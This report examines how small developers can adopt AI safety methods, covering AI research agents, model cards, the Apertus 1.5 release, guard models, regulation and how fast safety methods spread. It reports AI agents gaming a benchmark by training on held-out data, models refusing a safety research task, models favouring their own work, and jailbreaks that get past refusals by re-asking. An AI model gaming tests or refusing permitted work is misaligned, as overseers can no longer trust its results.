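A small developer that can't hire an experienced researcher may be able to use an AI agent instead. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark's eight research tasks include curating pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test only proposes experiments and reads reports about them. The same second model writes and runs the code every time, so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100.

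The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure is:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

Both figures are for reaching the same score. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2.

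Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. One attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Such models could greatly reduce the cost of adapting a published method, since trial and error took over 90% of Ai2's post-training compute. The multiplier might understate the gain for a small developer, because it probably doesn't have an expert of this standard.

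The models were weak at separating real improvements from random variation. The human experts who made the strongest attempts began by measuring how much the results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Scores on safety audits also vary from run to run, so an agent that accepted every small gain could spend its budget on changes that only appeared to help. A developer could instruct the agent to do what the experts did, though Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it began to write down predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by 38%, which was within the margin of error.

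TasteVal also gives the model a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four of the tasks and said only that a hidden score existed, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had known how the scoring worked. But alignment work is often more like the tasks with hidden scoring. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so an agent that relied on the available scores would probably have approved the update, as OpenAI did.

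Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) introduced the test, in which models have to gather the context and work out for themselves what a good result would be. People then grade the work by the standard they would apply to an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met this standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

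On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a model meant to stand in for an experienced judge. But the gap may close quickly. The best average in October was 65%, so if the two rounds are comparable, the leading score rose by 17 points in a few weeks.

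The two results are compatible because they measure different parts of research. TasteVal starts after somebody has chosen the problem and defined success, while Epoch's tasks include more of that earlier work. Other tests also suggest that models are weaker at choosing what to study. Anthropic asked models to pick the better of two proposals for safety research, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write over 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but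 fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests use human choices as the standard, so a good idea that no person would have had would count against the model.

An agent may also refuse the work. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. A small developer whose agent refused part of a safety project would have to find another model or a person to do that part.

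Other agents got their scores by breaking the rules, most often by training on data that the task reserved for checking progress. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every run and confirmed its findings by hand. The auditor flagged none of the newest models' final submissions. The researchers credit this partly to careful design of the prompts and tasks, and a small team might not take the same care.

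Checking an agent's work is especially hard for a small developer. If an agent reports that a safety method failed, the team needs to know whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. An experienced researcher could review the work and form an opinion, but the team is using an agent because it has no such researcher. A second agent could repeat the work, but that would double the cost, and both agents might make the same mistake.

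### Where experience still counts

Developers have written down, or built into software, most of what a team needs to apply a standard method. The gaps are mainly in how to decide what to measure and how to interpret the results.

| Part of the work | What a small developer can get | What still takes experience |
|---|---|---|
| Running the training | Libraries, recipes, logs of past failures | Suspecting a bug when a run finishes normally |
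| Finding good settings | Published settings, AI agents | Telling a real improvement from noise |
| Testing for known faults | Ready-made tests and automated audits | Choosing tests unlike the training data |
| Finding new faults | Advice to read transcripts and talk to the model | Noticing that something is off |
| Deciding on release | Checklists and other companies' safety reports | Weighing a vague doubt against good scores |

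The claim that a fully published method can fail when a new team tries it is therefore true of alignment, but less so than of lasers in the 1970s. Most of the failures so far happened because nobody had yet written down the relevant facts, and other developers could use those facts as soon as someone published them. The testers' unease about GPT-4o and the choice of research problems are the strongest candidates for knowledge that is hard to write down. Even these may depend partly on practice that more people could get, for example by reading many transcripts from good and bad models with the faults explained.

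A small developer probably needs an experienced person for only a few days before each release, to read the worst transcripts, talk to the candidate models and question the tests. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for commercial testers, three eight-hour days would cost $3,600. That is less than half the compute cost of 7B Instruct, but the developer would first have to find such a person, and most of them work for the leading companies.

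## What small developers do about safety, and why

A team that can afford an expert review, or any other safety measure, may still decide not to pay for it. Most of the evidence on what small developers do comes from model cards, the pages where they describe their models. This evidence is imperfect because a team may do more or less than it writes down.

### What developers disclose

Even large developers write little about how they protect open-weight models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular 2025 model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of October 2025. Six organisations mentioned choosing or filtering data for safety, though some meant post-training data. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone deliberately fine-tunes its model to do harm. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, releasing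 the model in stages, or ways to trace modified copies.

Casper and colleagues suggest that the developers may have used these methods without reporting it, or that the methods may not work well enough yet. Most of the ten developers are large organisations such as Alibaba, Google and Microsoft, so the survey provides little direct evidence about small teams. But it suggests that small teams have few documented examples to copy.

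*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a wider survey, covering the cards of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. It found a policy on acceptable use in 21.2% of the cards and safety-specific fields in 75.2%, but many cards contain only a warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of what the developer tested or which attacks worked.

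The 500 most popular models also exclude most work by individuals and small firms. The best evidence on these developers comes from *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for which Han and Takahashi collected thousands of public models that other people had fine-tuned from a few popular ones. They searched the model cards for relevant keywords and had a language model judge what each matching card documented.

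| Original model | Fine-tuned versions | Describe the task | Name the training data | Mention safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 1–2 billion parameters | 2,688 | 40% | 13% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,353 | 56% | 24% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 132 | 77% | 43% | 9% |

The true share of developers who report a safety measure is probably lower still, because a model card that says the model's refusals were removed can also count as mentioning safety. But many of these models are probably experiments that their makers never meant anyone to use. An earlier study by Pepe and colleagues, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), covered 159,000 models on Hugging Face and found information about bias for 18% of them.

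A safety note on a model's card is also weak evidence of how the model behaves. Han and Takahashi tested some of the models fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 1B. One, trained on an NVIDIA content-safety dataset, scored 14 percentage points worse on safety than Meta's own assistant version, while another, whose card did not mention safety, scored six points better than Meta's.

Many small developers may not know there is a problem. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning has made their model less safe. This is a judgement rather than a survey result, but it fits the low rates in the table. They also found that safety scores varied surprisingly with small, seemingly unimportant differences in the fine-tuning setup, so a team that runs only one test may be wrongly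 reassured. A team can also only test for misuse it has thought of, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

### How Apertus 1.5 was tested

Some developers outside the leading companies do much more. The Swiss team behind Apertus released version 1.5 in October 2026, adding image and audio understanding to its 8B and 70B models. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage safety process.

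The first stage trained the models to behave safely with ordinary users. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million fine-tuning examples, or 0.4%, taught refusals, so most of the safety training came later, through preference data. The 8B model also had a final round of training on the project's charter, a public statement of the values it should follow.

The second stage was a set of benchmarks. The team used three, on social bias, toxic language and hazardous knowledge, to guide its alignment work and kept the rest as independent checks.

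The results were mixed. On HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 35.2% to 26.5% for the 8B model and from 31.9% to 29.1% for the 70B. The share was 1.6% for Qwen3.5 9B and 39.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The 8B model complied with only 1.3% of direct requests but with 31.5% of requests using human-written jailbreaks. Both sizes became more likely to produce toxic text in a multilingual test. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its alignment.

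The third stage was a manual review that could block the release. Testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and tried to get help with weapons, disinformation, sexual abuse and other harms. They also tested versions of the models without refusals, to see what each could contribute to an attack once its safety training was removed.

Outside testers also had access before the release. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested the models' hacking abilities. The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory examined chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and its Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk. The Apertus team concluded that none of the findings justified withholding the models.

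Deciding whether to release the models took judgement. They consistently warned users about harmful health advice except in Serbian, but the team released them, partly because they did better than other common open-weight models. A hospital with Serbian-speaking patients might have decided differently. The team keeps the review's exact criteria private because they could help attackers, but it offers the review report on request.

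A small developer could copy much of what Apertus did. Holding back some benchmarks costs nothing, and a team can decide before testing which results would stop a release. It can also test a version of its model that does not refuse requests. Getting help from a government weapons laboratory would be much harder, because Apertus is a national project and such laboratories could not test every start-up's model.

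### Adding a guard model

A team that can't improve its model's behaviour can add a guard model to block harmful requests or answers. Casper and colleagues note that several large developers, including Alibaba and IBM, have released guard models alongside their main ones. OpenAI has released one too.

| Guard model | Parameters | How it judges a text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Safe, controversial or unsafe, in 119 languages |
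| Granite Guardian, from IBM | 2 or 8 billion in the first release | Yes or no for a chosen risk |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI | About 20 or 120 billion | Reasons about a policy that the developer writes |

The compute for these checks is cheap. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter guard needs about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations for a 1,000-token conversation. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could check a million such conversations in about 11 hours, for $22 at $2 an hour. But a small team with few users would pay mostly for idle time, since renting the GPU costs $48 a day however little it is used. The smallest Qwen3Guard takes up just over a gigabyte at two bytes per parameter, so it could often share a GPU with the main model. OpenAI's guard costs more per check because it generates reasoning before giving a verdict.

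Accuracy is harder to summarise, because each developer tests its guard on different data. IBM reported an AUC of 0.871 for Granite Guardian on harmful content, which means the guard rates a randomly chosen harmful text as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one 87% of the time. OpenAI has said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. But few small teams have that many examples, and with OpenAI's guard they can change the rules by editing the policy.

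Even an accurate guard can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag 1,998 harmless ones, so about 96% of its warnings would be wrong. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many customers, and reviewing them by hand at a minute each would take almost 35 hours. Raising the threshold for a warning would reduce the false alarms, but the guard would then miss more harmful requests.

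Han and Takahashi propose a different kind of add-on, a small patch to the fine-tuned model's own parameters. They find a direction for safe behaviour in the original aligned model's activations and convert it into a parameter change that anyone can load into other models fine-tuned from the same original, with no further training. On the Llama 3.2 1B models, fine-tuning had lowered the safety score by 4.9 points on average, and the patch raised it by 8.5, with little effect on general ability or on refusals of harmless requests. With Qwen3 1.7B, the safety gains came with sharper trade-offs. The patch has not been shown to withstand determined attackers, but it could be useful to a team that finds its model has become less safe and can't afford to retrain it.

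### What developers gain and lose

Customers can give a small developer a strong reason to work on safety. A hospital or bank may ask about testing before signing a contract, and a team that can't answer may lose the sale. Customers also find faults. A month before the Apertus release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried the models for practical use. One company found that a faulty setting let the 70B model keep generating text after calling an outside tool, so it made up the tool's reply.

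People who download free models seem to reward safety information much less. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety terms a model card contained. The identity of the developer mattered much more. All 500 models were popular, so the comparison might miss a difference between popular and unpopular models.

Reputation is another motive for adopting safety measures, and often a key one where the rules are still unsettled, according to François and colleagues. It probably matters most to well-known companies with many customers, since someone who uploads a model under a pseudonym has little to lose. But even large companies do not always publish what their own policies seem to call for. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models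 that year without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Legal liability could matter more, since it does not depend on publicity. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from December 9, 2026, explicitly include software. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so they would apply to a start-up that sells a medical assistant but not to a hobbyist who gives one away as open-source software. However, a firm with few assets can't pay for a very large harm, so the threat of a lawsuit may influence it less than it would a rich company.

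Some users also want models without restrictions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had intentionally removed the safety training, and 1,643 software projects that used or recommended such models. It classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious. The rest could have legitimate uses, such as security research or fiction. At least one company sells access to unrestricted models. A small developer whose model refuses too many requests may therefore lose customers who mean no harm.

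Many teams probably never weigh these reasons and keep whatever their tools provide. 10a Labs found that 30% of the projects used one family of unrestricted models, mainly because a popular download service let developers install it with a single command. The same convenience could help safety measures spread. If a training library added safety examples and ran a before-and-after test by default, many users would probably leave both on. Today, Hugging Face's standard model card has a section on risks, but developers can leave it empty.

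Casper and colleagues think private developers have limited incentives to work on safeguards for open-weight models, since the safeguards are expensive to develop and only somewhat robust. Most of the benefit also goes to people other than the developer. For example, a start-up whose model refuses to help with a cyberattack protects the possible victims, who are unlikely to be its customers.

### Whether alignment pays for itself

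Post-training certainly makes a model more useful and therefore easier to sell, since hardly anyone would pay for a text predictor that doesn't answer questions. Some people argue that because alignment has this effect, developers need no extra incentive to do it. But a small developer still needs to know whether the parts of alignment that concern safety also pay for themselves.

Xu and colleagues tested the Apertus 8B model after each stage of post-training, which lets readers separate some of the effects. All figures in the table are percentages.

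| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After DPO | After charter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 benchmarks | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| Using tools | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 48.2 |
| Agreement with the charter | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Refusing requests that look harmful | 3.6 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 81.5 |

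The average rose by almost eight points, but this is weak support for the claim because nearly all of the gain came from reinforcement learning and DPO, which also train general ability. The charter training, the stage most directly concerned with values, added only 0.2 points. Without the charter score, the average of the other 36 benchmarks fell by about 0.1. Scores for open-ended conversation improved, but most of the mathematics scores and the score for using tools fell. The charter training therefore did little harm to overall performance, but its gains did not clearly outweigh its losses.

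The last row shows a drawback that doesn't appear in the average. On a set of requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless, the model went from refusing almost none to refusing about four fifths. Some of these requests deserve a refusal, but a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose would probably find the earlier version more helpful. Xu and colleagues list this caution among the model's limitations.

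In the early Olmo 3 experiments, too, adding safety examples slightly reduced capability in one case and slightly increased it in the other. Developers therefore have little performance reason to add safety data or to leave it out.

Wanting to make a useful product gives a team little reason to pay for testing. An audit that finds nothing wrong doesn't change the product, and users may never notice a rare failure that the audit would have prevented. Usefulness is a much stronger reason to fix faults that customers see, such as ignored instructions or invented facts, than to prevent hidden misbehaviour or help with weapons, because a model can be very useful to its buyer and still be dangerous to other people.

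### How the law treats small developers

The law could require safety where customers don't demand it, but most of the new AI laws concentrate on the largest developers. They treat the number of operations used to train a model as a rough sign of its capability, and some add a test based on revenue.

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from documenting it and informing those companies. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its provider must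 also test it against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, even if it is open source.

A company that modifies someone else's model usually stays outside these rules. Under the guidelines, it becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and its duties then cover only the modification. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Even the upgrade to Apertus 1.5 trained the 8B model on about 4 trillion extra tokens, roughly 27% of the original 15 trillion, so an outside company could have done the same work without becoming a provider. The Act also calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply.

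These exemptions apply to the model, not the finished product. A start-up that builds an AI system for hiring or medical diagnosis may still fall under the Act's rules for high-risk uses, whatever its size and however little compute it used.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to follow California's approach and also focuses on large companies.

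No US federal law sets comparable duties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes general guidance on managing AI risks, which Özcan and colleagues describe as voluntary. A June 2026 executive order also called for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to top models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, argues that this framework has become a licensing system in practice. But it concerns the most capable models, so hardly any small developers would encounter it.

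Exemptions for small developers make sense as long as dangerous capabilities require a lot of compute. A law requiring every team to hire auditors would be hardest on those with the least money, and most of their models could do little damage.

### What compute thresholds would miss

The thresholds are easier to compare as sums of money. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, which gives these costs for a final training run at $2 an hour:

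| Threshold | Operations | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 7 million | $14 million |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 70 million | $140 million |

Even a national project can stay below the two higher levels. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For Apertus 1.5 70B, with about 17 trillion tokens in total, this gives:

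6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 70% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 7% of California's. The exemption seems reasonable in this case because the testers found little dangerous capability.

If general AI became much cheaper to train, compute would no longer be a good guide to how dangerous a system is. If a start-up could train a highly capable system with $1 million of compute, the training would take about 7 × 10²³ operations at the same prices, 14 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 140 times below California's. The start-up would probably have to meet the EU's basic duties on documentation and copyright, but neither law would automatically require it to test for dangerous abilities. California's strictest rules also have a revenue test, so a new company with no revenue would be exempt from them even if it passed the compute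 threshold.

The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or number of users, even if its training used little compute. But somebody first has to notice that the model is dangerous. If the start-up has not tested it and has no duty to report it, the Commission may learn of the danger only after the model is in use, when it would be too late to recall copies of an open-weight model.

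Lowering the compute threshold would catch more cheap systems, but it would also cover many harmless ones. At 7 × 10²³ operations, the rules for systemic risk would also apply to the smaller Apertus model, which took about 9 × 10²³. A capability test would better separate the harmless systems from the rest. For example, every developer of a general-purpose model could run a short set of standard checks before release. The checks would have to be cheap enough for small teams to afford, and regulators would still need a way to find out who had skipped them.

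## Whether safety methods spread as fast as capability

A small developer cannot use a safety method that exists only inside a leading company, even if laws or customers demand it. Many alignment methods were at first used only inside such companies and reached other developers months or years later. New capabilities spread from the same companies. If capabilities spread faster than safety methods, many teams will at times have a powerful model without the methods its first developers used to control it.

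### Two lags

The availability lag is the time from a company's first documented use of a method to the first open version that another team can run. The adoption lag is the time from that open version to common use, for instance when half of small developers apply the method to their new models.

The delay before a method becomes available and the delay before it becomes common have different causes, and their sum doesn't show which one needs attention. Suppose method A takes 2 months to become available and another 30 to become common, while method B takes 15 and then another 3. Earlier publication could save up to 15 months for B but at most 2 for A. Developers need a stronger reason to use A or an easier way to adopt it, such as a default setting in a popular training library.

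The table gives availability lags for one capability and four safety methods.

| Method | First documented use | Usable open version | Availability lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (capability) | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic's paper, December 2022 | Hugging Face's code and data, February 2024 | 14 months |
| Character training | Anthropic's description, June 2024 | *Open Character Training*, November 2025 | 17 months |
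| Automated audits | Claude 4 system card, May 2025 | Petri, October 2025 | 4–5 months |
| Input and output classifiers | OpenAI's moderation service, August 2022 | Meta's Llama Guard, December 2023 | 16 months |

Several of these dates are debatable. Anthropic had already used character training on Claude 3, released in March 2024, which would make the lag for that method 20 months. OpenAI had a cruder content filter before its moderation service, and open classifiers for toxic comments existed before Llama Guard. In May 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon, IBM and elsewhere released Dromedary, a model that learned from a short list of written principles. If that counts as an open version of Constitutional AI, the lag falls from 14 months to 5.

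The comparison also depends on how complete the open versions are. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and a paper but not its training data. This is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The open version of character training is more complete. Olmo 3 Think, released in November 2025, 14 months after o1-preview, was roughly as complete for reasoning. Other teams had published partial reproductions by then, so the lag for a usable reasoning recipe was probably shorter. Still, reasoning's lead over the safety methods shrinks a lot when both are held to the same standard of completeness.

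Automated audits spread about as quickly as a major capability, so it is possible for a safety method to do so, but five hand-picked cases can't show how fast safety methods usually spread. The table probably makes the lags look shorter than they are, because it leaves out every method that nobody outside its company has reproduced. Automated audits were also the only safety method in the table whose inventor released the open version. That may well explain why they spread so quickly, but it is only one case.

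Adoption lags are harder to measure because most have not ended. In December 2026, the open versions of the four safety methods were between 13 and 36 months old. None is clearly in common use among small developers, whose model cards seldom mention safety, so the lags are probably at least that long. When Anthropic released Petri, it named UK AISI and members of two research programmes as early adopters, but they study models, while most small developers are trying to build something with them.

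### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Developers can get a capability without knowing the method that produced it, because anyone can download an open-weight model that already has it. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore a better guide to how quickly capability reaches small developers than the history of any one technique.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the first day a public closed model reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. For DeepSeek-R1, that day was 130 days before its release. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, the gap was 64 days when its parameters were released on November 4. By December 3, it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

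Epoch AI averaged the lag between open-weight and closed models over a longer period, from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months under this lenient test, which the open-weight model passed if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. The lag rose to six months when the open-weight model had to have a strictly higher score.

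Other estimates measure different things. Mozilla compared the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking skills.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
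|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general index | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best US open-weight model, general index | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model, general index | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several benchmarks | 8 months |
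| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |

The estimates show no clear trend. Epoch AI put the general gap at an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025, and it has since widened slightly. The gap in hacking skills, which AISI estimated at 6–10 months for most of 2025, has narrowed.

The true gap is probably somewhat larger than most of these figures. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

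Even so, a lag of three to eight months is much shorter than the 14 to 17 months that three of the four safety methods took. Suppose a leading company introduces a new hacking ability and a safeguard against its misuse in January. At these speeds, an open-weight model would have the ability between April and September, and an open version of the safeguard would appear between March and June of the following year. Small developers would have the ability without the safeguard for at least six months. The comparison is rough because the capability lag measures results, while the safety lag measures methods.

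### What speeds safety methods up and what slows them down

A safety method spreads quickly when developers get it along with something else they want. Ai2's safety prompts reached Olmo 3 and Apertus because both teams reused the Tülu 3 data collection, which includes them. Preference training spread because it makes a model more useful, and a team that adopts it for that reason can add safety examples at little extra cost.

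Giving a method away also helps it spread. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell found that large companies fund open machine learning software partly to attract staff, influence the field's direction and make their own products more valuable. Whoever chooses a popular tool's default settings affects how its users work. The same motives could apply to safety tools, since a company whose audit becomes standard shapes what other developers test for.

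Developers are rewarded sooner for capability than for safety. A high benchmark score brings attention on the day of release and a low price brings users, whereas adding a safety method usually costs the developer money. Users can save money by switching to an open-weight model. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

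Leading companies also withhold details, as they did with character training. Maiya and colleagues published their own version and noted that open post-training still aimed only at the older goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Some methods may stay closed because of the data they need. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell expected companies to share tools for small datasets much more readily than systems built around petabytes of data, and a classifier trained on millions of private conversations could be hard to share for the same reason.

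Even a published safety method needs adapting and checking for each new model, while a downloaded model's abilities work immediately. Some safeguards don't come with the download. A company that controls access to its model can monitor use, block requests with a classifier and ban users, but AISI points out that developers can't apply these measures to every copy once the parameters are public. The effects of training a model to refuse are included in the parameters, but they may not provide much protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

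### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

Some safety scores do improve as fast as capability, because they largely measure the same thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models. They put the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a table, B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated:

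capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

PC₁, the first principal component, is the set of benchmark weights that spreads the models' combined scores out the most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table, so one combined score summarised most of the differences between the models. Finally, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with the safety scores oriented so that higher is always better.

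| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Commits fewer ethical violations in text games | −0.53 |
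| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge relevant to weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench track general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined have this problem. They call presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety "safetywashing", and a developer could do it on these benchmarks just by training a larger model.

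Whether calibration appears to improve with capability can depend on the formula used to measure it. A model is calibrated when it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores better because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

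A small developer that moves to a more capable base model can expect better scores for truthfulness and moral knowledge without doing any safety work, but not for resistance to jailbreaks or sycophancy. The new model will probably also contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A fair test of a safety method therefore has to keep the base model the same.

These correlations do not show that truthfulness is unimportant, or that capability alone causes the higher scores. More capable models often come from richer developers, who may also do more safety training. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with scale, and argue that safety researchers should therefore work on the problems that scale does not fix.

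Later studies suggest that such correlations are less stable than they look. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Safety, or Just Capability?*, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a recorded agent session was unsafe. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe sessions, but only 0.16 with the share of safe sessions that a model recognised. The second correlation had been 0.85 with only nine models. The correlation between R-Judge and another benchmark was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. Ren and colleagues had 26 models, so their largest correlations are probably real, but the smaller ones could easily change with a different selection of models.

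Newer results also conflict. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models generally behaved more safely on long computer tasks, though capability did not guarantee safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. Part of the disagreement is about what safety means, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents but be more dangerous if misused. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon.

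### The dual-use objection

If alignment methods also make models more capable, sharing them could speed up the development they are supposed to make safe. This concern is strongest for preference training, which rewards competent answers and which Ai2 now uses mainly to make its models more capable. Character training poses a different risk, because the same recipe can also instil a malevolent character. A developer with something to hide could also misuse an audit tool by adjusting its model until it passes the audit.

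How much this matters depends on what people could do without the published method. Preference training is already in every major library, so withholding a new variant would probably slow down very few developers. Someone who wants a malevolent model can get one by fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples, so they have little need for a carefully designed method. Making a model reliably well-behaved is harder, so a good method probably helps well-meaning teams more than malicious ones.

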